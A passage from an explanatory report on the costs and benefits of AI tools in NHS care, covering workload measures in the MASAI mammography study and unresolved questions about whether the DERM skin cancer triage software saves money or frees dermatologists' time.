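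Including those minutes could reverse the result. The single-run method accepted 59.5% of the 551 acute cases, and the five-run method accepted 61.3%. For every 1,000 cases, the five-run method would need 4,000 more runs but would send 18 fewer cases to clinicians. At £17 per review, that would save about £308, so the five-run method would be cheaper overall if each run cost less than about 8p. The difference in acceptance is only ten cases and could be due to chance, but computing costs alone can't show which method is cheaper.

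MASAI measured workload by the number of readings, which fell by 44%. Hours may have fallen by less, because radiologists may spend longer on an examination when nobody else will read it or when the software has marked several areas to check.

Studies can also leave out benefits. Walton and colleagues found no published study of DERM's cost-effectiveness in the NHS, and none of the skin cancer models they examined includes the benefit to other patients when a dermatologist's time is freed. That benefit could be large if people with painful skin diseases get earlier appointments. NIHR ARC KSS estimates that DERM saves 2,600 dermatologist appointments a year in an average trust with 4,320 suspected skin cancer referrals. But while the staff interviewed said services using DERM had transformed capacity, it was unclear whether DERM or teledermatology was responsible. NICE says it is still unclear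 whether DERM frees staff for other work.

The diagnostic costs in the company's model cover photography, software, readings and appointments, but not an independent audit. Walton and colleagues add that nobody has priced the photography clinics and other services that a hospital without teledermatology would have to set up. Estimates of the harm from missed cancers are uncertain too, because the models rely on expert opinion about how fast an undiagnosed skin cancer progresses.
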